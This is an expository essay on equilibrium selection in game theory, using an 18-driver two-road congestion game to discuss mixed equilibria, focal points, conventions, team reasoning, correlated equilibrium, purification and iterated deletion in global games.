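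All 18 drivers would be better off in any of the pure equilibria than with the lottery. This is awkward for Harsanyi and Selten, who normally give weight to such preferences. Van Damme illustrates their position with a game in which two players each choose a risky or a cautious option. Each earns 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both are cautious. If only one takes the risk, that player earns nothing and the other earns 3. Harsanyi and Selten recommend that both take the risk, arguing that rational players can rely on each other to aim for the outcome that is better for both. This reasoning does not help the 18 drivers, because it does not single out one of the 18,564 pure equilibria.

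Rationality alone does not single out the shared lottery either. In another equilibrium, eleven drivers always take the main road, five always take the side road, and the last two each take the main road with probability 0.6. Each of the last two expects 11 + 0.6 = 11.6 others on the main road, so both roads take 31.2 minutes on average and either is a best reply. The eleven need 30.4 minutes on average and the five need 29.4, and anyone in either group who switched would need 32.4.

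There are many more equilibria of this kind. If a drivers are committed to the main road and b to the side road, the remaining drivers find both roads equally fast only if each takes the main road with probability (11.6 − a)/(17 − a − b). This lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever a is at most 11 and b is at most 5, and the committed drivers never gain by switching. Counting every way to choose who is committed to which road gives 158,211,387 equilibria in which at least two drivers randomize.

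| Always main / always side / randomizing | Equilibria of this kind | Chance of a 12/6 split | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 6 / 0 | 18,564 | 100% | 30.0 |
| 11 / 5 / 2 | 668,304 | 48% | 30.2 |
| 0 / 0 / 18 | 1 | 19% | 31.2 |

Only the last row treats all 18 drivers alike. A theory that selects this row has to appeal to symmetry, because the drivers are equally rational in every row and their average trip is longest in this one.

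### Why would anyone use exactly 58/85?

A driver who expects the others to follow the lottery needs 31.2 minutes on either road, and would lose nothing by tossing a fair coin instead or by taking the main road every time. Yet the equilibrium depends on everybody using the right probability. If all the drivers took the main road with probability 0.75, it would take 33.5 minutes on average and the side road 27.75. In a pure equilibrium, by contrast, a driver who departs from the plan loses two or three minutes, and so has a reason to keep to it.

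One reply is that nobody needs to randomize. If a mixed strategy describes other people's uncertainty, Ann takes a definite road, and 58/85 is the probability that the other drivers assign to her taking the main road. This fits Aumann's view in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) that people can assign probabilities to everything, including another player's choice of strategy.

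Suppose it is common knowledge that all drivers are rational, and that each assigns the same probability p to any other driver taking the main road. If p were above 58/85, every driver would find the side road faster. All of them would know this, so they would be certain that nobody takes the main road, and p would be 0. If p were below 58/85, the same reasoning would make p equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so p must be 58/85.

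This argument supplies the knowledge of conjectures that Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems had to assume. If every rational driver accepts symmetry as a principle, the drivers can work out one another's conjectures without a history of play or a prior agreement. But the principle has to justify a lot, because, as Van Damme points out, treating mixed strategies as beliefs already presupposes that any two players think the same about a third.

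Knowing what to expect of one another doesn't tell the drivers in this argument which road to take. Ann learns that either road is a best reply, which she already knew from deletion. If each driver breaks the tie in a way the others cannot foresee, all 18 could choose the main road. The estimate of a 19 percent chance of a 12/6 split assumes that the drivers' choices are independent, so it may not match how often that split occurs. Harsanyi responded to the problem of indifference differently, by having small private differences between players lead each of them to a definite choice, but this gives up the premise that the drivers are exactly alike.

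### A limit on theories that cover every game

Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that recommends one strategy to each player in every game. A less ambitious theory would only sort each player's choices into rational and irrational ones and let the player pick any rational one. Such a theory might have to meet two conditions. First, a choice is rational exactly when it is a best reply to the player's beliefs. Second, those beliefs give no probability to the other players' irrational choices and some probability to every rational one, since nobody can predict how someone else will pick among equally good options. Cubitt and Sugden proved in 1994 that no theory can meet conditions of this kind in every game.

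A small game shows how they can fail. Ann, Bob and Carol each choose A or B. Ann wins a point if she chooses A and Bob chooses B. Bob wins a point if he chooses A and Carol chooses B, and Carol wins a point if she chooses A and Ann chooses B. Nobody can lose points, so A is always a best reply. B is equally good only for a player who is certain that the other person whose choice affects their score will choose A.

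Suppose that B is rational for Ann. Carol must then give some probability to Ann's choosing B, so A is strictly better for Carol, and B is irrational for her. Bob can therefore be certain that Carol will choose A, which makes B rational for Bob. But then Ann must give some probability to Bob's choosing B, so A is strictly better for Ann, and B is irrational for her. If we instead suppose that B is irrational for Ann, the same steps imply that it is rational.

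This cannot happen with two players. Van Damme reports a proof by Norde that every two-player game has an equilibrium in which each player plays all their best replies with positive probability, and such an equilibrium meets both conditions. If Carol leaves, and Bob now wins if he chooses A and Ann chooses B, a theory can count B as rational for Ann and irrational for Bob. Ann is then certain that Bob will choose A, so she does as well with B as with A. Bob has to allow for her choosing B, so he strictly prefers A.

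But this theory treats Ann and Bob differently, although their positions in the two-player game are identical. The impossibility returns under a weak symmetry requirement, that B be rational for both players or for neither. If B is rational for both, each must allow for the other's choosing it, which makes A strictly better, so B is not rational. If B is irrational for both, each is certain that the other will choose A, which makes B as good as A, so B is not irrational. The game has a symmetric equilibrium, as Nash's theorem guarantees, in which both players choose A. But a theory that selects this equilibrium has to rule out B even though B is an equally good reply.

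Neither result rules out the shared lottery in the 18-driver game. Either road can be rational for every driver if each expects 11.6 others on the main road, and this treats all the drivers alike. The pure equilibria also meet the two conditions if symmetry is not required. But the results do undermine the idea that equal treatment is part of rationality, since in some games it conflicts with other conditions that look just as reasonable.

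### Equal treatment or missing information

Step 2 can be interpreted in two ways. One is that any reason for Ann to take the main road is equally a reason for anyone else in the same position. The other is that the drivers share no information that would tell them apart. Both interpretations lead to the same lottery if the drivers know only the rules, but they have different implications if the drivers also know something else, such as one another's names. On Harsanyi and Selten's approach, the solution must still depend only on the structure of the game. If symmetry only reflects missing information, the drivers can use whatever they know.

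Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, take the second approach. They study repeated games in which the players have identical preferences but are uncertain how their partners will respond to having several equilibria, which limits how far they can coordinate their choices. The central idea, as Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, is that players may use only *attainable* strategies and choose the best of these for the group. Attainable strategies treat indistinguishable choices alike, and indistinguishable players use the same strategy. If Ann and Bob play once, the best attainable strategy is for each to toss a fair coin.

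When a game is repeated, players can use their past choices to tell options apart. In one of Haller and Crawford's games, two players each have three options and want to match, but neither knows the other's labels. Both start by choosing at random. If they match, they repeat their choices. If they don't, each rules out their own first choice and the option that would have matched the other's first choice, and both take the one that remains. They are certain to match by the second round, because their first choices give them common reference points that they lacked at the start.

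Goyal and Janssen object that this works only when there is a single best rule. With two options, the players can choose at random until they match, and then either repeat their choices or both switch every round. The two rules are equally good, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they no longer match. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players still have a coordination problem, but in choosing a rule instead of an action. Their objection does not affect the 18 drivers' shared lottery, which is the only symmetric equilibrium of a game played once.

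A defender of the first interpretation might argue that treating everyone alike is at least prudent. Tewolde and colleagues give an example based on the game of chicken, in which two players can each give way or press on, and both lose 10 if neither gives way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each gives way 90 percent of the time, so they collide in only 1 percent of games. If each instead aims for the equilibrium they like best, both press on and collide. The 18 drivers run much less risk of this if they consider only the pure equilibria, because every trip takes 30 minutes in all of them, so no driver has a favourite. If each driver picked one of the 18,564 pure equilibria at random and followed their own part in it, each would take the main road with probability 2/3, and the average trip would take 31.1 minutes. This is slightly shorter than in the symmetric equilibrium, although choosing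 this way is not itself an equilibrium.

The second interpretation assumes less about the players' rationality and explains why the answer should change with what they know. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, formalize this by representing the information in the players' *frame*, their shared way of describing the game, as a set of symmetries consistent with the payoffs. The same payoffs allow several such sets, and which one applies depends on how much the players can tell apart. If 18 drivers know only the rules, any two of them are interchangeable. If they also have a commonly known list of names or numbers, their information is no longer symmetric, although the payoffs still are.

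Even the order in which people act can distinguish them. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* describes a symmetric two-player game that stops being symmetric once it is common knowledge who moves first. One equilibrium then seems more likely if the first player moves first, and the other may stand out if the second player does. Eighteen drivers who all knew their departure order would be distinguishable in the same way, even if travel times depended only on how many took each road.

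## The view that labels, conventions or signals select an equilibrium

Drivers who know only the rules can all use the same lottery and accept an average trip of 31.2 minutes. But most people who face a coordination problem also know details such as names, places in a queue, habits or road signs. According to a view that owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis, people use such details to settle on one equilibrium.

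### Numbering the drivers

Suppose the 18 drivers are numbered 1 to 18 and the numbering is common knowledge. They could all follow the rule that drivers 1 to 12 take the main road. This rule selects one of the 18,564 pure equilibria, a 12/6 split in which each driver knows which road to take. A structural protocol could not do this, because it cannot depend on names or numbers.

The rule that the twelve highest numbers take the main road works just as well. It sends drivers 7 to 18 to the main road and drivers 1 to 6 to the side road. The drivers may run into trouble if they do not all follow the same rule:

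| Who follows which rule | Cars on main / side road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows "lowest twelve" | 12 / 6 | 30 |
| Everyone follows "highest twelve" | 12 / 6 | 30 |
| 1–9 follow "lowest", 10–18 follow "highest" | 18 / 0 | 42 |
| 1–9 follow "highest", 10–18 follow "lowest" | 6 / 12 | 38 |
| Each driver tosses a coin between the rules | 12 / 6 on average | 30.8 |

In the third row, all 18 drivers end up on the main road, although each follows a rule that would have produced an equilibrium if everybody had followed it. This could happen if drivers at each end of the list favoured the rule that puts their own end on the main road. Random disagreement does much less harm. Both rules send drivers 7 to 12 to the main road, and if the other twelve chose between the rules by coin toss, they would all join them on only one morning in 4,096.

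Numbering the drivers therefore lets them select an equilibrium, but they still have to select a rule. Any choice of six numbers for the side road defines a rule, so there are as many rules as equilibria. Most are hard to describe, but several are simple, including "every third driver takes the side road". As in Goyal and Janssen's objection to Haller and Crawford, the drivers now have to coordinate on a rule instead of on their actions.

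### Focal points

Schelling argued in 1960 that people often solve such problems by finding a *focal point*, an option that each expects the others to recognize as the obvious one. He tried this on a sample that he admitted was unscientific. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. He also asked where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if neither knew where the other would be. Most of them, who came from around New Haven, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

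People looking for a focal point do more than report what comes to mind first. Those who may name any number tend to pick favourites such as 3, 7 or 13, but when Schelling's respondents had to match one another, two-fifths of them chose 1. It is unique as the smallest positive number, whereas many numbers are favourites. Similarly, when a map showed one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

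These are all matching games, but Schelling also tried a game in which two players had to end up in different positions. One received a sheet marked with an X and could erase it, while the other received a blank sheet and could add an X. They won only if exactly one sheet had an X at the end, in which case its holder received $3 and the other player $2. Eighteen of the 22 players with the X left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with the blank sheet left it blank. At these rates, a random pair would succeed about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both tossed coins.

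Both players could follow the same instruction, "leave your sheet as it is", and still end up with different sheets, because the sheets differed at the start. Likewise, all 18 numbered drivers can follow the rule "the lowest twelve take the main road", although it sends them to different roads. A public label therefore turns a game in which players must choose different actions into one in which they must choose the same rule.

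In another of Schelling's games, three players, called A, B and C, each wrote down the three letters in some order. If all three lists agreed, the players whose letters came first, second and third received $3, $2 and $1. Of the 40 respondents, 33 chose alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 who played as C and stood to receive the least from it. A random group of three would have agreed on that order about 55 percent of the time.

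Agreement is much harder to reach with 18 drivers, but it does not need to be perfect. If each driver followed "lowest twelve" with probability 33 in 40, and "highest twelve" otherwise, all 18 would follow the same rule on only about 3 percent of mornings, yet their average trip would still take just 30.5 minutes.

### Conventions and precedents

A focal point gives players a reason to expect one equilibrium instead of another, which common knowledge of rationality does not. Lewis looked for such reasons in what people have done before. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* traces his ideas to Schelling's work on games of pure coordination. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation to which everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do.

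Lewis also required a convention to be a *coordination equilibrium*, in which nobody would be better off if any one person, including themselves, had acted differently. Ann and Bob meet this condition when they take different roads, since both would need 100 minutes if either switched. The 18 drivers do not, because if one of the twelve drivers on the main road moved to the side road, the other eleven would need 28 minutes instead of 30. Each driver wants to keep the rule but would gain if somebody else on the same road broke it. The numbering rules are therefore conventions only in a looser sense, such as the one in *Convention for One Thought*, which treats the pure equilibria of the matching game as its conventions.

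According to *The normativity of Lewis conventions* (Guala, 2013), precedent selects the equilibrium in Lewis's model. Eighteen strangers who choose once have no precedent for their own game, so they would have to borrow one from a similar situation. *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012) quotes Lewis's warning that there may be more than one analogy to follow. His example is a telephone call that is cut off. If I called you yesterday and also called back when we lost the connection, the precedent could be that I call back or that the original caller does. If you call me today and we are cut off again, these two readings conflict.

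Numbered drivers could face the same ambiguity. They may know that people with low numbers usually go first, but going first could mean getting the main road or being among the six on the side road. If they had played yesterday with different numbers, they could also disagree about whether the precedent applied to the numbers or the people.

Guala objects that Lewis's theory misses an important aspect of real conventions because it does not treat them as norms. In Lewis's account, a driver who breaks the rule loses two or three minutes but has not necessarily done anything wrong. A norm could give drivers a further reason to conform, and so a further reason to expect others to conform, but they would still need to know which rule was the norm.

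### Asking what "we" should do

Focal points and conventions give players expectations about what others will do, without changing individual rationality. Team reasoning changes the question a player asks from "what should I do, given what I expect of the others?" to "what should we do?" *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Michael Bacharach's definition, in which a person who team reasons works out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team and then does their own part in it.

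The matching game Hi-Lo shows the difference. Two players receive 10 each if both choose A, 9 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A seems the obvious choice, but individual rationality does not rule out B, because B is the best reply for a player who expects the other to choose it. A team reasoner chooses A because it is the best option for both players.

Team reasoning is less decisive for the 18 drivers. A team that wants to minimize total travel time should split 11/7, even though this is not an equilibrium. There are 31,824 ways to do so, all equally good for the team. A team that also values equal travel times may prefer 12/6, but that still leaves 18,564 assignments, and each driver must work out which route to take before they can do their part.

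Without labels, the team does best if all drivers use the same lottery, the one with the shortest average trip. Individually rational drivers would abandon this lottery, but team reasoners would not, because the team gains nothing if everybody abandons it. With numbers as labels, the team can do better by following a rule based on them, and team reasoning gives its members a reason to do so. However, team reasoning does not determine whether the rule should use the lowest numbers or the highest.

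Each member also needs to know that the others reason as a team. *The logic of team reasoning* (2003) sets out a principle under which people act as team members only if they are assured that others have endorsed it. Common knowledge that everyone is individually rational does not provide that assurance.

### What people do in one-time matching games

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested how often people reason in this way. At the University of Trento, 126 students played 18 different games, each once, with changing partners and no feedback until the end. In every game, two players each chose one of three circles and earned money only if they chose the same one. Two of the circles had payoffs that were the same or mirrored each other, so the third was the only one that a pair could single out by its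 payoffs. The third was always the best choice for a team that could not tell the other two apart.

| Payoffs in euros for matching on the twins | Payoffs for matching on the third circle | Share choosing the third circle |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (11, 11) | 96.0% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | 88.9% |
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | (12, 9) | 19.8% |
| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | 13.5% |
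| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | 1.6% |

In the fourth game, both players would have earned €9 if both had chosen the third circle. Most tried for €10 and had no good way to choose between the twins. Judging by the players' choices, random pairs would have matched about 42 percent of the time and earned about €4.20 on average. Few individuals were making a mistake, though, because so few others chose the third circle that choosing it would have earned only about €1.20 on average.

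The students were more likely to choose the third circle when it paid both players equally, and less likely when the two matching circles both paid more. Faillo and colleagues compared team reasoning with the theory that people respond to what they expect less sophisticated players to do. Each theory predicted choices badly in some games, and the same people followed the team's interest in some games but not in others. Faillo and colleagues doubt that any single theory will explain behaviour in coordination games.

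The circles also differed in position, but position didn't stand out enough to be much use as a label. When the twins were on the left and right, 63 percent of those who chose one of them chose the left. Two such people would match about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they chose between the twins at random.

Even a prominent label may fail to coordinate players who prefer different outcomes. Faillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which students in Chicago tried to choose the same building, either the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, or the AT&T Building. They did well when both buildings paid the same, but no better than chance when each player earned slightly more from a different building. A later study of bargaining games found that labels still helped when players' interests conflicted, but less than when their interests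 agreed.

These findings suggest that a numbering rule would work better in the 18-driver game, where everyone's trip takes 30 minutes in every equilibrium, than in the minority game, where each rule has winners and losers. But matching experiments like these do not test whether people can agree on who does what. Faillo and colleagues described the players only as "you" and "the other" so that no label could tell them apart. Drivers need labels for people as well as for roads, and must agree on which driver label goes with which road label.

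### Signals and correlated equilibrium

A signal can spare players the search for a focal point. Schelling imagined a department store with a sign suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth. That sign would be enough for Robert and Liz to find each other, but the 18 drivers need a signal that can send different people to different roads.

Suppose a traffic centre draws one of the 18,564 equilibrium assignments at random and privately tells each driver which road to take. A driver sent to the main road knows that eleven others were sent there too, so he expects the trip to take 30 minutes if he obeys and 33 if he doesn't. A driver sent to the side road expects 30 minutes if he obeys and 32 if he doesn't. Neither driver needs to know which road any other driver was told to take. Each driver wants to obey if the others do, so the centre's lottery is a *correlated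 equilibrium*.

In the shared mixed equilibrium, each driver randomizes separately, whereas the traffic centre randomizes once for everyone and can therefore always send exactly twelve drivers to the main road.

The centre could also announce the whole assignment, or toss a coin in public and use "lowest twelve" for heads and "highest twelve" for tails. Any public lottery over equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, because each outcome selects an equilibrium for the drivers to follow.

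Private recommendations can achieve more than public lotteries over equilibria. Aumann shows this with a version of chicken in which two players earn 6 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player earns 2 and the other earns 7. A mediator picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player gives way, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own action. A player told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to give way or press on, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from pressing on. A player told to press on knows that the other will give way, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. Each player earns 5 on average, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium. No public lottery over equilibria gives both players at least 5.

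The same method can slightly improve on 12/6. Suppose the centre arranges an 11/7 split with probability 4/11 and a 12/6 split otherwise, choosing at random which drivers take each road. A driver sent to the side road cannot tell which split it is and expects 31.2 minutes on either road, so he gains nothing by switching. Drivers sent to the main road strictly prefer to obey. The average trip takes 29.98 minutes, about one second less than in any pure equilibrium. The plan would fail if the centre made the split public, because on 11/7 mornings each side-road driver could save three minutes by switching.

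### Rationality as if there were a signal

Aumann's theorem applies even without a traffic centre. He describes a state of the world completely, including what each player knows and chooses. The players share a common prior over these states, learn different things about the actual one, and each make the best choice given what they have learned. The prior can be treated as the lottery and each player's own choice as their recommendation. Since that choice was the best one given everything the player knew, the player could not do better on average by following a different rule, such as taking the side road whenever they would have taken the main road. The distribution of choices is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

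The correlation may come from a shared background alone. In one of Aumann's examples, two people may have gone to the same business school, and a third person who does not know what it teaches may still expect them to act alike.

With a common prior, the theorem limits how likely all 18 drivers are to end up on the same road. Adding up the conditions for obedience across the drivers gives a probability of at most about 2.4 percent that they all take the side road, and at most about 10 percent that they all take the main road. Neither limit holds without the common prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* states the result for both cases. The equilibrium is "objective", with one set of probabilities for everybody, only if there is a common prior. Otherwise, each player may have their own probabilities, and Aumann finds that this excludes very little.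 His example is a zero-sum game in which both players expect to win 3.

Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that probabilities should depend on information, so people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Preferences are personal, but we criticize people who let them affect their estimates of probability. Hédoin (2016) replies in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that this defence is purely formal, and that it is hard to say what the assumption means for actual players. He suggests treating it instead as an assumption that players reason in the same way from what they share.

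Even if we accept the common prior, many correlated equilibria remain, including every lottery over the pure equilibria. Aumann also proves the converse of his theorem, that for each correlated equilibrium, some pattern of information would lead rational players with a common prior to it. The theorem therefore determines the form of the drivers' expectations but not their content. Hédoin reports the economist Herbert Gintis's proposal that social norms fill this gap by directing each player to a part, as a choreographer would.

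### Do people follow recommendations?

Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested whether people follow private route recommendations. They analysed data from 33 students at the University of Southern California, who each chose among three routes 100 times. Travel times depended on road conditions that the students could not observe. Before each choice, a student saw the possible travel times, a recommendation that was worth following on average, and a rating from 1 to 5 based on earlier participants' reviews. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and students followed the recommendations very often.

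But the design encouraged them to do so. The experimenters told the students to follow a recommendation with a likelihood proportional to the rating, and paid a bonus of up to $10 for choosing as earlier participants had. Each student also played alone, and the computer derived the travel times from earlier participants' choices. The experiment shows that people can learn to trust good recommendations, but it doesn't show that 18 people choosing at once would trust each other to follow them.

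Zhu and Savla report that almost all earlier experiments on correlated equilibrium used two-player games such as chicken. In them, people followed recommendations more when they understood how the mediator generated them, when obeying gave a higher payoff than the ordinary equilibria, and when they trusted the other player to obey. The traffic centre's 12/6 plan gives no higher payoff than the pure equilibria, so its appeal would depend mostly on trust that others will obey and on the lack of any other way to choose an equilibrium.

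### Part of rationality or an addition to it?

Schelling thought that people do use labels and that they should. In his view, a theory of correct play must leave players at least as well off as they could be without it. Drivers who ignore a common list of numbers and use the shared lottery do worse than if they all followed the same rule for using the list, and it is odd to call the lottery more rational. If the list is common knowledge, drivers who ignore it also ignore evidence about what others will do.

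Team reasoning strengthens this case. Suppose one rule stands out to all 18 drivers, and they can either all follow it or each pick an equilibrium at random. This is a kind of Hi-Lo game, in which following the rule is better for everyone. If it is rational to choose the better option in Hi-Lo, it seems rational to follow the rule here too.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that salience alone gives a rational person no reason to act. A driver should follow the salient rule only if the others will, and they are in the same position. Common knowledge of rationality is consistent with all the drivers expecting "lowest twelve" and with all of them expecting "highest twelve", so something else must determine which rule they expect. Lewis allowed that people may tend to pick the salient option as a last resort, or expect each other to do so. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*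 (2003) argues that later game theorists overlooked some of the most valuable parts of his theory, which rests on an explicit analysis of how people reason. The Chicago experiment supports the view that something besides rationality is involved, since students stopped using the Sears Tower to coordinate when payoffs differed slightly, even though it was just as famous as before.

If being rational means choosing a best reply to one's beliefs, Gilbert's side has the better argument, and Schelling concedes much of it. He held that finding a focal point may depend more on imagination than on logic, and that nobody can work out by reasoning alone how well people will find one. A driver who ignores the salient rule makes a mistake if the other 17 follow it, but whether they will is a fact about those drivers that can't be deduced from the rules of the game and their rationality.

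## The view that differences between players remove the problem

Labels and signals publicly distinguish identical drivers, but real drivers are rarely identical. One likes the view from the side road, another hates its speed bumps, and a third wants to buy bread on the way. On one view, game theorists create the many equilibria by assuming such differences away. A driver with a private reason to prefer one road can choose without a lottery or a numerical label.

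### Small tastes in place of lotteries

The economist John Harsanyi proposed this idea in 1973 to explain why indifferent players would behave as a mixed equilibrium requires. He argued that the payoffs in a game leave out small likes and dislikes that fluctuate at random. A player who takes these into account is almost never indifferent and so has one best choice. That choice looks random to the other players, who cannot observe the player's tastes.

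Suppose each of the 18 drivers has a private preference for the main road of between −1 and +1 minute, where a negative number means a preference for the side road. These preferences are independent and uniformly distributed. If each driver takes the main road with probability p, the main road takes 85p − 58 minutes longer than the side road on average, so a driver should take it if their preference for it exceeds that difference. The probability of this is (59 − 85p)/2, which equals p when p = 59/87, or about 0.678. Each driver then takes the main road unless they prefer the side road by more than about 21 seconds. If preferences are at most six seconds either way, p is 0.6819, and as they shrink further, p approaches 58/85, the probability in the shared lottery.

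In this version, no driver has to choose a probability. Harsanyi proved that the same construction works for the mixed equilibria of almost all games. The construction is called *purification* because it replaces a mixed strategy with pure ones.

However, his theorem also covers pure equilibria. A driver's liking for one road is worth at most a minute, and leaving a 12/6 split loses them two or three, so each driver still wants to stay on the road the equilibrium assigns them, even if they like the other one. All 18,564 pure equilibria therefore remain equilibria. Purification explains how 18 drivers could behave as in the shared lottery without tossing coins, but it gives them no reason to expect that equilibrium rather than another.

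### When tastes leave only one equilibrium

Tastes can remove the pure equilibria only if they can outweigh the delay that one car causes, which is easiest in a very large group. The following example, a worked calculation rather than a published result, uses the identical-roads game with a *continuum* of drivers, meaning so many that no single car affects the traffic. If a share x of drivers choose road A, the trip takes 20 + 80x minutes on A and 20 + 80(1 − x) minutes on road B. Each driver has a private liking for A worth between −w and +w minutes, and these likings are spread evenly over that range.

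If the drivers expect a share x on A, they expect A to be slower than B by 160(x − ½) minutes. Those who like A by more than that will take it, and their share is

½ − (80/w)(x − ½),

with 0 and 1 as the limits. The more drivers people expect on A, the fewer choose it, so the expected and actual shares can agree at only one point, x = ½. Both roads then take 60 minutes. Everyone who likes A takes A, everyone who likes B takes B, and almost nobody is indifferent. Without tastes, the even split would still be the only equilibrium load, but any half of the drivers could be on A. With tastes, the equilibrium also determines who they are. This is true however small w is.

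Tastes must be stronger in smaller groups for the equilibrium to be unique. With N drivers whose tastes are independent, it is unique if w is more than 80/N minutes, which is what a driver loses by leaving an even split. Any two drivers face the same traffic except for each other, so the likings at which they switch roads can differ only because each expects something different of the other. This implies that the gap between their switching points equals 80/(Nw) times itself. If w is more than 80/N, that fraction is below 1, so the gap must be zero and all drivers switch at the same point. With 50 drivers, w has to exceed only 1.6 minutes, but if it doesn't, all 126 trillion pure equilibria remain. For Ann and Bob, w has to exceed 40 minutes.

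In *Uniqueness, stability and comparative statics for two-person Bayesian games with strategic substitutes*, Dekel and Pauzner (2019) found a similar dividing line in a class of two-player games. In one of their examples, two firms each decide whether to invest, knowing only their own cost, and investing pays more if the other firm stays out. If costs vary enough, the only equilibrium is one in which both firms use the same cost cutoff, investing only when their cost is below it. If costs are too similar, that equilibrium still exists but is unstable, because after a small departure the firms' best replies move further away from it. The stable equilibria are then a mirror-image pair, in which one firm invests at costs that would deter the other.

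Dekel and Pauzner apply the same model to careers. Men and women with identical ranges of tastes choose between a better-paid job and one they may like more, and then pair up at random into households. Extra income matters less to someone whose partner already earns well. If tastes are similar enough, one sex chooses the better-paid job more often in the stable outcomes, but nothing in the model determines which. The two groups differ only in name, so they face the same problem as the drivers of choosing between mirror-image equilibria.

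### Can the drivers reason their way to it?

Even if an equilibrium is unique, players may be unable to deduce it from common knowledge of rationality alone. If the continuum of drivers also know w and that tastes are evenly spread, they can apply repeated deletion to the share of drivers on A.

Let w = 100. Travel times on the two roads can differ by at most 80 minutes, when one road is full and the other empty. A tenth of the drivers prefer A by more than 80 minutes and will take it whatever the others do, and another tenth will always take B. Everyone can work this out and so knows that the share on A will be between 0.1 and 0.9. Travel times can then differ by at most 64 minutes, which settles the choice of every driver whose preference is stronger than 64 minutes, or 18 percent of drivers on each side. Each further round removes a fifth of the remaining range of possible shares.

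| Rounds of deletion | Possible shares on A if w = 100 | Possible shares on A if w = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.244 to 0.756 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.494 to 0.506 | 0 to 1 |

With w = 60, deletion never starts. Even the driver who likes A most would take B to save 80 minutes if they expected everyone else on A. Every driver can therefore justify either road, as in the 18-driver game. The even split is still the only equilibrium, but the drivers cannot deduce it.

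Deletion can start only if some drivers would take one road whatever the others did. When tastes are evenly spread, deletion that starts also finishes, but with other distributions it may not. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, analysed almost the same game with tastes that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This distribution always includes a few people with extreme tastes, so deletion always starts. Morris and Shin show that it finishes only if tastes vary enough, which for the two identical roads means a standard deviation of at least about 64 minutes. If the standard deviation is 50 minutes, about 5 percent of drivers are committed to each road, but deletion stalls once the possible shares on A have narrowed to between about 0.1 and 0.9. If drivers expect a share of 0.9 on A, about 0.1 of them will take it, and if they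 expect 0.1, about 0.9 will, so deletion cannot rule out either share.

Whether uncertainty shrinks from round to round depends on how many drivers switch roads when the forecast changes slightly. If the expected share on A rises by one percentage point, A becomes 1.6 minutes slower relative to B, and drivers whose tastes fall within that 1.6-minute band switch. With w = 100, the band contains 0.8 percent of drivers, so the response is smaller than the change in the forecast and uncertainty shrinks. With w = 60, the band contains 1.3 percent, so the response is larger than the change in the forecast.

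### Guesnerie's test

In *Anchoring Economic Predictions in Common Knowledge*, the economist Roger Guesnerie (2002) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test for economic predictions. Economists often assume that people correctly foresee the equilibrium, and he asks when that foresight would follow from common knowledge of rationality and of the economic model. He first assumes it is common knowledge that the outcome lies within some range around the equilibrium. He then works out which outcomes could result if everyone chose a best reply to some belief within that range, and repeats the step with the new range. If the ranges close in on the equilibrium, he calls it "strongly rational". A local version starts with a range as small as one likes.

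In his main example, many farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. Suppose everyone knows that the price will be within €10 of its equilibrium. If each extra euro of expected price adds 2 tonnes to the total crop, the crop will be within 20 tonnes of its equilibrium. If it takes 4 extra tonnes to lower the price by a euro, the price will then be within €5, and after another round of the same reasoning, within €2.50. With the two figures reversed, a range of €10 would grow to €20. The equilibrium therefore passes the test if supply responds less to the price than demand does.

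The even split fails even the local test when w = 60. Suppose it is common knowledge that the share on A will be between 0.49 and 0.51. The drivers' best replies could then produce any share from about 0.487 to 0.513, so the share might fall outside the range they all supposedly know it will be in. No contradiction arises if it is common knowledge that the share will be *exactly* one half. Guesnerie considers this fragility a serious defect in a prediction that is supposed to rest on rationality, because the slightest doubt is enough to undermine it.

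Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni, in *Expectational Coordination in a class of Economic Models*, also assume a continuum of people and compare two kinds of situation. In the first, people want to do more of something when others do more of it. A unique equilibrium then always passes the test, so it is enough to count equilibria. In the second, which includes congestion, people want to do less when others do more, and a unique equilibrium may fail the test.

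For the second case, they propose applying the response to forecasts twice. When w = 60, a forecast that everyone will take A leads everyone to take B, and a forecast that everyone will take B leads everyone to take A. Each forecast therefore returns to itself after two steps, although neither is an equilibrium. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni prove that the lowest and highest forecasts that return in this way are the bounds of what remains after deletion. Reasoning therefore leads players to the equilibrium only if no other forecast returns to itself after two steps. When w = 100, two steps reduce any departure from an even split to 64 percent of its size, so no other forecast returns to itself.

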